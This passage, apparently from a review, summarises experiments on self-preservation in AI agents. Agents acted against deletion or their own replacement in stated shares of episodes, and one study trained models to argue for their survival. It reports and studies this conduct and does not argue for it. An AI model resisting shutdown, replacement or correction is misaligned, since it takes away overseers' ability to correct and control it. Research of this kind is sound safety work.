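When Zhang and colleagues replaced the threat of permanent deletion with the threat of a restriction, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the needed outcome fell from 24% to 12%. In another comparison, agents took a short test. They acted against their replacement in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to it, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. These differences suggest that a threat to the agent itself can affect its behaviour.

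Other comparisons point to concern for the task or for other people. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when the memory also contained a free clinic's only copy of its notes. Agents were at least as likely to oppose a cut that would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as one that would remove the agent (51%). Across all episodes with self-preservation, the agents cited their own fate in 37%, the task in 30% and other people in 19%, though these stated reasons may not be the real ones.

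Zhang and colleagues also consider role-playing, limited ability and reasonable deference to a human as explanations for some cases. The models' suspicion that they were being tested seems less important, since telling them that it was an evaluation reduced self-preservation only from 68% to 60%.

In most of these experiments, the threat is explicit and close. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation and finds weak positive evidence in both, but notes that they tested reactions to acute threats, not preventive action over a long period. Resistance after a shutdown notice shows that a model can respond to a clear sign, but not that it would look for signs of a distant shutdown and prepare for it.

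Training can also change how strongly a model argues for its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on short answers that treat a model's continued operation as worth preserving, because shutdown would lose unfinished work and accumulated context. The researchers then tested the models in 36 longer conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events. Training on answers rewritten to explain these reasons produced the strongest self-preservation. In one conversation, which a judge rated 8 out of 10, the model argued clearly for its survival but did not refuse to comply or deceive anyone.
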